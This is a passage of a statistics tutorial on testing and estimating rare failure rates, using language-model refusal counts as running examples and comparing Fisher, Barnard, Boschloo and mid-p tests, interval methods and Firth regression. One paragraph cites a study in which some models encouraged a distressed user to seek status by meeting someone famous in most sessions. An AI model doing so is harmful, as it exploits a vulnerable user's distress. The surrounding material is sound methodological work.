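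In a one-sided ranking, adding a refusal to the group with the property or removing one from the other group should not lower a table's rank. Many rankings satisfy this condition, so "Barnard's test" is a family of tests. R Documentation's *Barnard's Unconditional Test*, the manual page for the R package DescTools, lists six methods. Barnard's own method starts with the most extreme table and repeatedly adds whichever eligible table keeps the p-value lowest. Fay and Hunsberger note that this is slow to compute. A common alternative, and SciPy's default, is to rank tables by the pooled score statistic Z.

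With that ranking, the running example gives these totals, counting large values of Z in either direction:

| Common refusal rate | Average refusals in 2,000 prompts | Probability of a table at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 0.008 |
| 0.155% | 3.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.6% | 12 | 0.011 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0.009 |

The maximum, 0.017, is the p-value. Pearson's test uses the same statistic, but its p-value of 0.009 is accurate only when refusals are common. About half of the 0.017 comes from a single table, in which the model refuses two prompts and both have the property. Z is 2.83 for that table and 2.61 for the observed one, so by this statistic, two refusals are stronger evidence than the twelve observed. Fisher's test reverses the order, with a one-sided p-value of 0.040 for the table with two refusals and 0.019 for the observed one.

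#### Finding the maximum

Software can miss the peak near 0.155% because it is narrow. The R package Barnard, described in R Documentation's *Barnard's Unconditional Test*, searches in steps of 0.1 percentage points by default. In the running example, the highest value on that grid is 0.0164, at a rate of 0.2%, which is close enough for most purposes. SciPy starts from 32 sampling points by default. If they were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, they would be about three percentage points apart, and a search that tested no rates between the first two would return about 0.009 instead of 0.017. When failures are rare, an evaluator should use a finer search or check rates near zero separately.

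The ranking of the tables matters even more than the search. If an evaluator ranked them by the plain difference between the two refusal rates, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.35. A difference of 1.125 percentage points is unusual when refusals are rare, but if both groups had a true refusal rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in the same direction, about a third of the time. The p-value would therefore depend on a 50% refusal rate, which twelve refusals in 2,000 prompts clearly rule out.

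Roger Berger and Dennis Boos proposed searching only the rates inside a confidence interval for θ and then adding the interval's error probability to the p-value. A 99.9% interval here runs from about 0.19% to 1.4%. Searching only that range and adding 0.001 reduces the p-value for the plain difference from about 0.35 to roughly 0.06. With the pooled score statistic, the p-value would instead rise slightly, from 0.017 to 0.018.

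### Boschloo's test

R. D. Boschloo's test, published in 1970, follows the same three steps but ranks the tables by their Fisher p-values. In the one-sided version, a table counts as at least as extreme as the observed one if its one-sided Fisher p-value is 0.0191 or less. A table with twelve refusals in total meets this threshold if six or more of them came from prompts with the property. With thirteen refusals, the minimum is seven, because six would give a p-value of 0.03.

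For any total number of refusals, the tables with a Fisher p-value of at most 0.0191 have a combined probability of at most 0.0191. It is usually lower because the possible p-values are far apart, and with thirteen refusals it is only 0.007. The average over all totals is therefore also below 0.0191, whatever the common refusal rate. So Boschloo's p-value is never larger than the Fisher p-value it starts from, and Boschloo's test detects every association that Fisher's test detects.

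In the running example, the average is about 0.010 at a common rate of 0.6%. It is highest, at 0.017, near a common rate of 50%, where a typical table has about 1,000 refusals and the possible p-values lie much closer together. This maximum is Boschloo's one-sided p-value, and doubling it gives 0.034. These values are only slightly below Fisher's 0.019 and 0.038 because Boschloo's test allows for common rates far higher than the observed rate.

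### How the choice of test changes the result

| Test | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's chi-squared | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Chi-squared with Yates's correction | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| Fisher's exact | 0.019 | 0.019 or 0.038 |
| Fisher's with mid-p | 0.011 | 0.011 or 0.023 |
| Barnard's, pooled score statistic | 0.017 | 0.017 or 0.034 |
| Boschloo's | 0.017 | 0.034 |

In cells with two values, the second is double the one-sided p-value. At a threshold of 0.05, an evaluator would report an association whichever of these tests they used. At 0.01, they would report one only if they used Pearson's test without the correction.

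That single positive result is poor evidence that the stricter standard has been met. If there were no association, six or more of the twelve refusals would fall among the 400 prompts 1.9% of the time. Under Barnard's calculation, which doesn't fix the total number of refusals, a chi-squared statistic of at least 6.79 can occur up to 1.7% of the time. Either way, the evaluator would be accepting a false alarm rate well above 1%. Someone who chose the test after seeing the table could also get whichever answer they preferred at the 0.01 level, so the test and the two-sided definition belong in the analysis plan.

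### A Fisher test on refusals of biology prompts

Weidener and colleagues used Fisher's test in *RefusalBench* to check an exception in how Anthropic's models treated protein research. Among the prompts about proteins from high-priority pathogens, four Claude models refused every request in seven of the eight task categories. In the eighth, which asked for bioinformatics scripts, they refused only 35%. The researchers sent each prompt to each model five times. There were five scripting prompts and 42 others, so the rates correspond to these counts:

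| | Refused | Not refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Other tasks | 840 | 0 | 840 |

All 65 responses that were not refusals came from the 100 scripting trials. If the task had made no difference, this would have had a probability of C(100, 65)/C(940, 65), or 4.86 × 10⁻⁷⁵, which is the p-value that Weidener and colleagues report.

The 940 trials were not independent. Each prompt appears 20 times in the table, and a model that answers a prompt once is likely to answer it again. The models also behaved similarly. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed in only six of 703 matched trials across the whole benchmark. The researchers accounted for repeated prompts in their regression analysis, but the Fisher test treats all trials as independent.

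A rough check is to count each prompt once, by whether any of its 20 trials produced a non-refusal. The 65 non-refusals must have come from at least four of the five scripting prompts, since three prompts could supply only 60. None of the other 42 prompts had any. Fisher's test on four out of five against none out of 42 gives a p-value of 0.00003, and five out of five would give a smaller one. The exception looks real for these models, but the evidence is much weaker than a p-value of 4.86 × 10⁻⁷⁵ suggests. Five prompts are also a small basis for conclusions about scripting requests in general. A p-value can't show whether Anthropic intended the exception or overlooked it, and Weidener and colleagues consider both explanations.

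The same study reports a second Fisher test, which compares scripting with other tasks among DeepSeek R1's responses to the benign prompts about human proteins. The odds ratio is 101 and the p-value is 2.92 × 10⁻¹⁸. Counts of 20 failures in 25 scripting trials and 8 in 210 others reproduce both figures. These trials also include five runs of each prompt. Nearly all of the 28 failures were replies that the judges labelled off-topic, truncated or empty. Under the study's stricter definition of refusal, which requires the model to decline or deflect the request, R1 refused in only one of the 235 benign trials. The test is therefore strong evidence that R1 handled these scripting prompts badly, but not that it refused them.

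## How the tests compare on false alarms and power

Fisher's and Barnard's tests are both exact, but they can give different answers because Fisher's test treats the total number of failures as fixed and Barnard's does not. Statisticians have argued about which approach is right since the 1940s. Choi, Blume and Dupont (2015), in *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*, trace the dispute to disagreements about how much information the total carries, which probability model fits the data, and how much it matters that Fisher's test has a false alarm rate below the chosen significance level.

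### Does the number of failures carry information?

Fisher's supporters, including Yates, hold that the total number of failures provides almost no information about an association, and the running example supports this. The model would refuse exactly twelve of the 2,000 prompts about 11.5% of the time if every prompt had a refusal rate of 0.6%, and also if the rate were 1.5% for 400 prompts and 0.375% for the rest. The total therefore does not help the evaluator choose between these two explanations.

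Statisticians call a quantity ancillary if its distribution does not depend on what they want to estimate. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains why Fisher's test fixes the total number of refusals, and acknowledges that this total is only approximately ancillary. The approximation fails when the two groups' refusal rates are extremely far apart. For example, suppose each group has ten prompts. If a model refuses every prompt in one group and none in the other, the total is always ten. If each prompt has a 50% chance of being refused regardless of group, the total is ten only 18% of the time.

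Opponents of fixing the total emphasize the information this loses. *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons* (Martín Andrés, Herranz Tejedor and Álvarez Hernández, 2015) cites a loss of up to 26%. Choi and colleagues find that the loss is often close to zero, which is compatible because 26% is a maximum. Fay and Hunsberger also cite Herman Chernoff's result that the total carries little information unless the rates are very far apart, and that its share of the information shrinks as the sample grows. When both failure rates are around 1% and there are thousands of prompts, fixing the total therefore loses little information, as Fisher's supporters argue.

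### Treating the total as fixed when it was not

Fisher's test treats the total number of refusals as fixed, even when the study left it to chance. Egon Pearson and Oscar Kempthorne argued that the test suits only studies that fix both margins in advance, which evaluators rarely do. Martín Andrés and colleagues add that fixing the total discards most of the possible tables, which in the running example reduces them from 642,001 to 13. But most of the discarded tables contain hundreds of refusals, so they have little bearing on a model that refused twelve prompts. The number of possible tables limits which p-values can occur, but it doesn't measure how much information the data hold about the property.

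Choi and colleagues defend treating the total number of refusals as fixed with an analogy. Researchers who win a grant to study 200 patients ignore, in their analysis, the chance that the application could have failed and left them with no patients. Likewise, an evaluator whose filter happens to leave 2,000 prompts treats that number as fixed. The analogy is imperfect because the number of prompts is unrelated to the refusal rates, while the number of refusals is slightly related to the difference between those rates.

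*What is a randomization test?* (2022) gives a stronger argument for holding the total number of refusals fixed when the researcher assigns the property at random. Suppose an evaluator adds a phrase to 400 of 2,000 prompts, chosen at random, and twelve of the 2,000 draw refusals. Under the sharp null hypothesis, the phrase changes no response, so the same twelve prompts would have drawn refusals whichever 400 received the phrase. The hypothesis therefore fixes the total, and a test that lets the total vary cannot be a test of that hypothesis. When nobody assigned the property, as with a prompt's topic, this argument needs the extra assumption that the property is distributed as if at random.

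Barnard later gave up his test. In 1984 Frank Yates defended fixing the total, and most of the statisticians who commented on his paper, including Barnard, agreed. But many later reviewers have favoured tests that let the total vary, mainly because these tests have more power.

### What the false alarm rate should average over

Fisher's test limits the false alarm rate separately for each possible total. An unconditional test, which lets the total vary, limits only the average rate over all totals, so its rate can exceed the limit at some totals if it stays below the limit at others.

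Suppose an evaluator wants at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly claiming that a property increases refusals, and uses the mid-p-value with the running example's group sizes. With ten refusals in total, the evaluator would claim an association if at least five were among the 400, which happens by chance 3.2% of the time. With eleven refusals, the evaluator would need at least six, which happens by chance 1.1% of the time. An evaluator who sees ten refusals knows that the 3.2% rate applies, so a supporter of Fisher's test would say that the average rate across different totals is irrelevant. *Six Statistical Senses* gives a similar defense of conditioning, which is that the analyst knows a conclusion is equally reliable whichever situation produced it. The opposing view is that a false alarm rate describes what happens over many studies, which will have different totals.

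Yates also argued that researchers place too much weight on fixed thresholds and should report p-values instead. Reporting p-values makes the gap between the stated and actual false alarm rates less important. But p-values from Fisher's test still tend to be too large when there are few failures, and developers still need some threshold to decide whether to investigate a property.

#### Guarding against implausible failure rates

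An unconditional test has to control false alarms at every possible common failure rate, including implausible ones such as the 50% that determined Boschloo's p-value for the running example. The Berger–Boos method described earlier reduces this problem by searching only a confidence interval for the common rate.

In *An Integer Programming-Based Approach to Construct Exact Two-Sample Binomial Tests*, Baas, Racah and colleagues (2026) calculated power for 60 people with a 1% success rate and 240 with a 10% rate. An unconditional test that ranked tables by the pooled score statistic had 55% power, compared with 71% for Fisher's test. The Berger–Boos method raised the unconditional test's power to 82%. The method does not help when the worst case already occurs at a low common rate, as it does with the same ranking in the running example.

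Araujo-Voces and Quesada (2021), in *An Exact, Unconditional, Nuisance-Agnostic Test for Contingency Tables*, average over every common rate from 0% to 100% instead of taking the worst case. Their m-test gives each rate equal weight, which makes every total equally likely:

P(x, y) = [1/2,001] × C(400, x) C(1600, y) / C(2000, x + y),

where x and y are the numbers of refusals with and without the property. The p-value is the sum of all such probabilities that are no larger than that of the observed table. For the running example, it is about 0.11, because most of the weight goes to tables with hundreds of refusals. Araujo-Voces and Quesada found that their test had more power than Fisher's and Barnard's, but they simulated groups of only 10 and 7 and drew the success rates evenly from the whole range. The m-test also limits false alarms only on average over those rates, so it is not exact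 in the sense used here. An evaluator who knows that failures are rare has no reason to weight all rates equally.

### Why Fisher's test is conservative when failures are few

A test is conservative if its actual false alarm rate is below the stated one. Fisher's test is conservative because, for a given total, only a few p-values are possible. This table gives the smallest number of refusals among the 400 prompts that would bring the one-sided p-value to 0.025 or less.

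| Total refusals | Needed among the 400 | Actual false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 6 | 1.9% |
| 13 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 29 | 1.8% |

With two refusals, the evaluator can never report an association, because both fall among the 400 by chance 4% of the time. With more refusals, each possible number of refusals among the 400 is less likely, so the possible p-values are closer together and one is usually nearer the threshold. The average false alarm rate is about 0.2% if every prompt has a 0.1% chance of refusal and 1.2% if the chance is 0.6%.

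Baas and colleagues found the same pattern with nearly equal groups of 148 and 132. At a stated level of 2.5%, the false alarm rate of Fisher's test was 1.9% when half of the outcomes were failures, but only 0.35% when 1.5% were. A Berger–Boos test that ranked tables by the mid-p-value had rates of 2.4% and 1.05%, so letting the total number of failures vary reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

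### How much power the conservative tests lose

The next table applies five tests to the running example's group sizes, again with a one-sided threshold of 0.025. The first two columns of figures give the false alarm rate when all prompts have the stated refusal rate. The last column gives the power, or the probability of detecting the fourfold difference between refusal rates of 1.5% and 0.375%. All figures are approximate.

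| Test | False alarms at 0.1% | False alarms at 0.6% | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's | 0.2% | 1.2% | 52% |
| Boschloo's | 0.4% | 1.3% | 53% |
| Unconditional exact, ranked by mid-p | 1.5% | 2.1% | 60% |
| Mid-p, used directly | 1.5% | 2.1% | 60% |
| Pearson's chi-squared, uncorrected | 8.9% | 3.3% | 67% |

Boschloo's test gains little here because it controls false alarms even at refusal rates near 50%. Ranking the tables by the one-sided mid-p-value works much better. The test is still exact because the evaluator takes the worst case over every refusal rate the two groups could share, but the possible p-values spread more evenly over small totals. For the running example, this test gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.012, or 0.024 when doubled, compared with 0.038 for Fisher's test.

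Pearson's test has the most power, but only because it raises too many false alarms. For example, if 400 of 2,000 prompts had the property and the model's only refusal was on one of those 400, the chi-squared statistic would be 4.0 and the two-sided p-value 0.045. But a single refusal would fall among those 400 prompts by chance a fifth of the time.

#### Earlier power studies

Power depends on the two true rates, so researchers comparing tests must choose which rates to consider. Fay and Hunsberger review several such comparisons. Antonio Martín Andrés and Arsenio Silva Mato averaged power over all pairs of rates with equal weight and found that Barnard's original method performed best. Because that method is slow to compute, Martín Andrés and other colleagues looked for a substitute and found that the mid-p-value approximated it best. Devan Mehrotra and colleagues found that, when group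 sizes differ, ranking tables by the pooled score statistic can give much more power than ranking them by the unpooled version, which estimates the variance separately in each group.

Another study in the review, by Karim Hirji and colleagues, calculated the mid-p-value's false alarm rate in 3,125 combinations of sample size and common rate. Typically, 90–95% of the combinations had an actual false alarm rate at or below the stated level of 5%.

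In Fay and Hunsberger's own calculations, the mid-p ranking also generally had more power than rankings based on score statistics. Ranking tables by the estimated ratio did particularly badly. With 20 people per group and success rates of 40% and 80%, it had almost no power, compared with 73% for the mid-p ranking. The estimated ratio is infinite whenever one group has no successes, however many the other has, so it is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

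#### The integer-programming study

Baas and colleagues treated the design of a test as a knapsack problem. Each possible table is an item, and counting it as evidence of an association adds some power but also some risk of a false alarm. A computer finds the set of tables with the highest average power whose false alarm rate never exceeds 2.5%. Baas and colleagues compared this knapsack test with Fisher's test and two Berger–Boos tests in trials of 20 to 300 people. The following results are for groups in a 1:4 ratio where one group has a success rate of 1%.

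| People in each group | Success rates | Fisher's | Pooled score, Berger–Boos | Mid-p, Berger–Boos | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 1% and 19% | 71% | 79% | 79% | 82% |
| 20 and 80 | 1% and 21% | 53% | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| 240 and 60 | 1% and 9% | 72% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 60 and 240 | 1% and 10% | 71% | 82% | 82% | 83% |

The knapsack test's advantage over Fisher's test is largest when failures are rare. For groups of 60 and 240, it had 12 percentage points more power when one rate was 1%, but only 1.8 points more when averaged over all pairs of rates. The average understates the advantage for an evaluator of rare failures because it gives those cases little weight.

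They also reanalysed a Merck trial in which 8 of 148 people in one group developed a rash, compared with 1 of 132 in the other. Fisher's one-sided p-value was 0.027, just above the 0.025 threshold, while the other three tests gave values between 0.013 and 0.0144. With only nine events, the choice of test decided whether the result was statistically significant.

The knapsack test is impractical for most evaluations. Baas and colleagues needed up to about two hours to compute it for a trial of 300, and computing time rises steeply with sample size. Its advantage over the two Berger–Boos tests was usually small, averaging about 1.2 percentage points in the cases they tabulated. For larger trials, they recommend either Berger–Boos test, or the ordinary mid-p-value if a slight excess of false alarms is acceptable.

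### Approximate tests with large, unequal groups

An approximate test can exceed its stated false alarm rate even with a large sample. Baas and colleagues calculated false alarm rates for several such tests with up to 10,000 people. With 10,000 people split into groups in a 1:4 ratio, the unpooled Z test had a maximum false alarm rate of about 5%, twice the stated 2.5%. They also advise against the pooled Z test, which is equivalent to Pearson's test without the correction. Of the approximate tests they considered, the mid-p-value test exceeded the stated rate by the least.

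The unpooled test goes wrong because it estimates each group's random variation from that group's own failures. Suppose a model refuses none of the 400 prompts with a property and four of the 1,600 without it. The estimated variation in the smaller group is then zero, as if its refusal rate were known to be exactly 0%. Z is −2.0, and the two-sided p-value is 0.045, which suggests that the property makes refusals less likely. But even with no association, all four refusals would fall in the larger group 41% of the time.

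The same test can also miss a real excess of refusals. In the running example, six refusals among the 400 prompts inflate the estimate of random variation, so Z falls to 1.8 and the two-sided p-value rises to 0.07. An evaluator using this test would be too quick to conclude that a rare property reduces refusals and too slow to conclude that it increases them.

### More data can lower the power

Exact tests can also behave in ways that users may not expect. The previous section's example, in which a test rejects the hypothesis of no association while the matching interval includes it, comes from Fay and Hunsberger's list of such behaviors. They also show that adding an observation can weaken a result whatever its outcome. Comparing five successes out of nine with seven out of seven, they get a two-sided p-value of 0.0496 from an unconditional test based on the score statistic. Adding one person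 to the second group raises the p-value to 0.051 if that person succeeds and to 0.172 if not. The extra person also lowers the power from 62% to 54% when the true success rates are 40% and 90%.

Fisher's test has the same problem when failures are few. In the running example's design, a significant result requires six refusals among the 400 prompts when there are twelve in total, but seven when there are thirteen. If the true rates are 1.5% and 0.375%, the probability of a significant result falls from 61% to 50%. Power still rises overall as failures accumulate. However, checking the p-value after every new refusal and stopping when it looks best would raise the false alarm rate.

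Score-based rankings can also produce contradictory conclusions when the hypothesis is a specific nonzero difference. In one of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, the claim that a new treatment's failure rate is less than 2.5 percentage points above the old one's has a p-value of 0.0226. The weaker claim that it is less than 2.6 points above has a larger p-value, 0.0240. This is one reason they prefer the mid-p ranking.

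### Choosing a test for failure rates near 1%

Fay and Hunsberger recommend one-sided Fisher tests for speed, unconditional exact tests for more power, and the mid-p-value when an exact guarantee is not essential. They advise against seeking the greatest possible power, because it makes the calculations harder and can produce contradictory results. Their suggestion for the risk difference, to rank tables by the plain difference in rates and break ties, is unsuitable for rare failures. Ranking by the plain difference gave the running example a one-sided p-value of about 0.35, and breaking ties barely changes it, since few tables have exactly the same difference. For the risk ratio and odds ratio, they suggest the mid-p ranking, which also works for the difference.

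None of these studies covers the running example directly. The exact comparisons by Baas and colleagues stop at 300 people. Their averages include pairs of low rates such as 1% and 2%, but they report power for an individual pair that low only at the Merck trial's group sizes, which were nearly equal. Their calculations for samples of up to 10,000 assume that both groups have the same rate and vary it in steps of one percentage point. The lowest rate above zero is therefore 1%, or about 100 failures in the largest sample. They did not examine rates such as 0.1%, where Pearson's test performs worst in the table above.

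The results for small trials are still relevant because, when failures are rare, the tests depend mainly on the number of failures and the ratio of the group sizes, and much less on the number of prompts. In the trial with groups of 240 and 60, the expected numbers of successes were 2.4 and 5.4, not far from the six refusals in each group here. Replacing Fisher's test gained about eight percentage points in both cases.

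For two groups of independent prompts with unequal sizes and failure rates near 1%, the best choice is therefore an unconditional exact test that ranks outcomes by the one-sided mid-p-value. The evaluator should double the result if a difference in either direction would matter. If software for that test is unavailable, the ordinary mid-p-value is a good substitute, as long as the evaluator reports that its false alarm rate is not guaranteed. Fisher's test is preferable when the evaluator assigned the property at random or wants the guarantee to hold for the observed number of failures. It is also safe as a quick check, since a significant result already meets this stricter standard. A non-significant result, however, is weak evidence that the property makes no difference.

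## Estimates and intervals when a cell is empty or nearly empty

A significance test can help an evaluator decide whether a property is associated with refusals, but judging how strong the association might be requires an estimate and a confidence interval. Both become unreliable when a group has only a few failures, and some standard formulas give no usable result when it has none.

### One group with no failures

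The textbook interval for a single rate shrinks to a point when the model refuses nothing. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show the same problem on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions. Some of the textbook intervals have no width at all, and others extend below 0% or above 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using a normal curve for averages of large samples.)

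A better upper limit comes from asking which true rates would make a clean record unlikely. If the true refusal rate is p, the chance of no refusals in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a model refuses none of n prompts, the 95% upper limit on its refusal rate is about 3/n. After no refusals in 300 prompts, the limit is 0.99%, or roughly 3/300. In *HealMed*, Gemini-3-Flash refused none of 3,600 medical questions, so the upper limit on its overall refusal rate is about 0.08%. Each of the nine languages has 400 responses, so the limit for any one language is 0.75%, which is higher than GPT-4o's overall refusal rate of 0.44%.

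Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, notes that a test with no failures can support the claim that the failure rate is below, say, 1%, but never that it is exactly zero. The upper limit assumes that the evaluator chose the number of prompts in advance. An evaluator who keeps checking the interval and stops when it looks good needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

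#### Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals

The rule of three gives only an upper limit, while the Clopper–Pearson interval has two limits and works for any number of failures. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number, or more, would have that probability. With no failures, the lower limit is zero. The method is exact, so its coverage is never below 95%.

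The Wilson interval contains every rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The Wilson interval estimates the random variation from each candidate rate in turn, whereas the textbook formula uses only the observed rate. When the observed rate is zero, the textbook interval therefore has zero width, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84).

| Method | 0 of 300 | 6 of 400 | 6 of 1,600 |
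|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | 0.31% to 2.69% | 0.08% to 0.67% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.69% to 3.23% | 0.17% to 0.82% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.55% to 3.24% | 0.14% to 0.81% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than they need to be. But Wilson intervals can contain the true rate too rarely when that rate is very low. With one refusal in 400 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval starts at 0.044%. If the true rate is just below that, the interval excludes it whenever the model refuses any prompt, which happens about 16% of the time, so coverage is only 84%. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice when an evaluator expects fewer than one failure in the whole sample.

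### Why two intervals for the running example disagree

In the running example, the simplest interval for the risk difference is

p₁ − p₀ ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/400 + p₀(1 − p₀)/1,600],

which runs from −0.10 to 2.35 percentage points and includes zero. The usual interval for the odds ratio starts from its logarithm, whose standard error is

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) = √(1/6 + 1/394 + 1/6 + 1/1,594) = 0.58.

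Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.58 on the log scale is the same as multiplying and dividing the odds ratio by 3.12. The resulting interval, 1.3 to 12.6, excludes 1. An evaluator could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same twelve refusals.

The interval for the difference is inaccurate because it extends equally far in both directions. For six refusals in 400 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the long-run average runs from about 2.2 to 12.9 refusals per 400 prompts, which is 3.8 below the observed count and 6.9 above it. A symmetric interval therefore extends too far down and not far enough up. The limits are more evenly spaced as ratios, a factor of 2.7 below the count and 2.2 above it, so the log scale suits small counts better.

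Robert Newcombe's interval for the risk difference, published in 1998, fixes this by borrowing its width from the two Wilson intervals. If these run from l₁ to u₁ with the property and from l₀ to u₀ without it, the limits are

lower = (p₁ − p₀) − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − p₀)²]

upper = (p₁ − p₀) + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₀ − l₀)²].

For the running example, the interval is 0.20 to 2.87 percentage points, or 20 to 287 extra refusals per 10,000 prompts. It excludes zero, which agrees with the odds ratio and all the tests in the earlier comparison.

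Newcombe's interval is still an approximation. If the model had refused only two prompts, both among the 400, the interval would exclude zero, although chance alone would produce that split 4% of the time. An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage can use the exact interval for the odds ratio, which contains every value that Fisher's test does not reject when its one-sided p-value is doubled. In the running example, this interval is about 1.1 to 15.

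### When the odds ratio is infinite

Suppose a model refuses 5 of 300 prompts with a property and none of 300 without it. The odds ratio is (5 × 300)/(295 × 0), which is infinite, and the standard error includes 1/0. A common fix, the Haldane–Anscombe correction, is to add 0.5 to every cell:

(5.5 × 300.5)/(295.5 × 0.5) = 11.2.

The 95% interval on the log scale then runs from 0.6 to 203.

Much of this result comes from the correction. The squared standard error is 2.19, of which 2.00 comes from the half refusal added to the empty cell. The estimate also depends heavily on the constant added. Adding 1 to every cell gives an odds ratio of 6.1, and adding 0.1 gives 52. The exact interval, which requires no added constant, runs from 0.92 to infinity. It only just includes 1, because if the property made no difference, all five refusals would fall in the same group about 6% of the time.

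The correction can also create an association when the groups differ in size. If the model had refused none of the 2,000 prompts in the running example, adding 0.5 to each cell would give an odds ratio of 4.0, only because one group is four times as large as the other. The interval would run from 0.08 to 202, which is so wide that the estimate is worthless. An evaluator who ranked many properties by corrected odds ratios would tend to put rare properties with no failures near the top.

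Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Capitulation*, used the correction to compare three models. In one test, a distressed user asked how to meet someone famous, and Lee recorded whether the model encouraged this as a way to gain status. GPT 5.4 did so in all 100 sessions, Grok 4.1 in 98 and Claude 4.6 in none. The corrected odds ratio for GPT against Grok is 5.1, but the two models differ by only two sessions and the p-value is 0.497. For GPT against Claude, where the split is perfect, the ratio is 201², or 40,401. With a perfect split, the corrected odds ratio depends only on the number of sessions, so 50 sessions per model would have given 101², or 10,201.

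### Logistic regression and separation

Evaluators often want to study several properties at once, such as a prompt's language and its topic. Logistic regression does this by modelling the log odds of failure as a sum:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the prompt has the corresponding property and 0 if not. With a single property, e^β₁ is the odds ratio from the two-by-two table. With several, e^β₁ is the odds ratio for the first property when the others stay the same. Software usually estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable.

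An empty cell also leaves β₁ without a finite maximum-likelihood estimate. In the example with five refusals in one group and none in the other, the probability of the data under the model keeps increasing as β₁ grows. Statisticians call this separation. It occurs when a property, or a combination of properties, perfectly predicts the outcome for at least some of the prompts. With many properties in the model, separation can occur even if no property's two-by-two table has an empty cell.

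Software may not make the problem obvious. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) gives an example from a survey of 659 people about trips to a lake in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it. A standard R function stopped after 15 iterations and reported a coefficient of 15.98 for the fee, which implies an odds ratio of 8.7 million. The standard error was 603 and the p-value was 0.98. An analyst who looked only at the p-value might drop the fee from the model, even though paying it perfectly predicted a visit. A huge coefficient with an even larger standard error is a warning sign of separation, and Rusch and colleagues provide software that checks for it directly.

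#### Firth's penalty

David Firth's method keeps the estimates finite by adding a term to the log-likelihood. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020), in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*, write it as

ln L(β) + ½ ln |I(β)|,

where L is the likelihood and |I(β)| is the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data pin down the coefficients. With two groups, this determinant is proportional to p₁(1 − p₁)p₀(1 − p₀). The method therefore maximizes

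p₁ᵃ(1 − p₁)ᵇ p₀ᶜ(1 − p₀)ᵈ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₀(1 − p₀)].

The square root raises each exponent by one half, so in this simplest case Firth's method is the same as adding 0.5 to every cell. For 5 of 300 against 0 of 300, it also gives an odds ratio of 11.2.

The intervals can differ a lot, however, even when the estimate is the same. Statisticians usually pair Firth's method with a profile likelihood interval, which contains every odds ratio that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. In this example it runs from about 1.3 to 1,500, which excludes 1, whereas the log-scale interval runs from 0.6 to 203. The profile interval better reflects how little the data limit the odds ratio from above. But its lower limit is too high for an evaluator who wants an exact guarantee, since the exact interval starts at 0.92.

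#### Simulations with rare events

In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016) tested Firth's method in 45 simulated scenarios, with 1,000 datasets for each. The scenarios had ten explanatory variables, 500 to 3,000 observations and event rates of 1% to 10%. Firth's method gave the least biased coefficients in most scenarios where the variables had real effects. Its intervals also performed well. Coverage ranged from 93.9% to 96% across all the methods except ridge regression.

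The predicted event rates were less accurate. Firth's method overestimated the average rate by as much as 19.4% of its value. With 3,000 observations and a 1% event rate, the error was about 18%. The method in effect adds about half an event and half a non-event for each coefficient, including β₀, which pulls every prediction towards 50%. In the running example, this adds one refusal to the original twelve and raises the average predicted rate from 0.60% to 0.65%. If the model had refused only two prompts, the average predicted rate would be 50% too high.

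Puhr and colleagues propose two remedies that both remove the average bias. FLIC keeps Firth's odds ratios but re-estimates β₀ so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. FLAC adds a variable that distinguishes the real observations from the artificial ones. FLIC is simpler for an evaluator who wants to report Firth's odds ratios alongside predicted failure rates.

These simulations are only partly relevant to a study with a dozen refusals. Every scenario had at least 25 expected events, separation occurred in at most 4 of 1,000 datasets, and the researchers excluded those datasets. The simulations therefore show that Firth's method works when the failure rate is low but at least 25 failures are expected, and they provide little evidence about how it performs with empty cells.

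Ridge regression is another way to keep coefficients finite. It penalizes the sum of their squares, and analysts usually choose the strength of the penalty by how well the model predicts held-out data. Šinkovec and colleagues show that under separation this procedure can set the penalty to zero, because the unpenalized model may predict the held-out data well even though its coefficients are infinite.

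### Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each rate is before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. A common prior for a single rate is the flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k failures in n prompts, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, as if the evaluator had seen one extra failure and one extra success.

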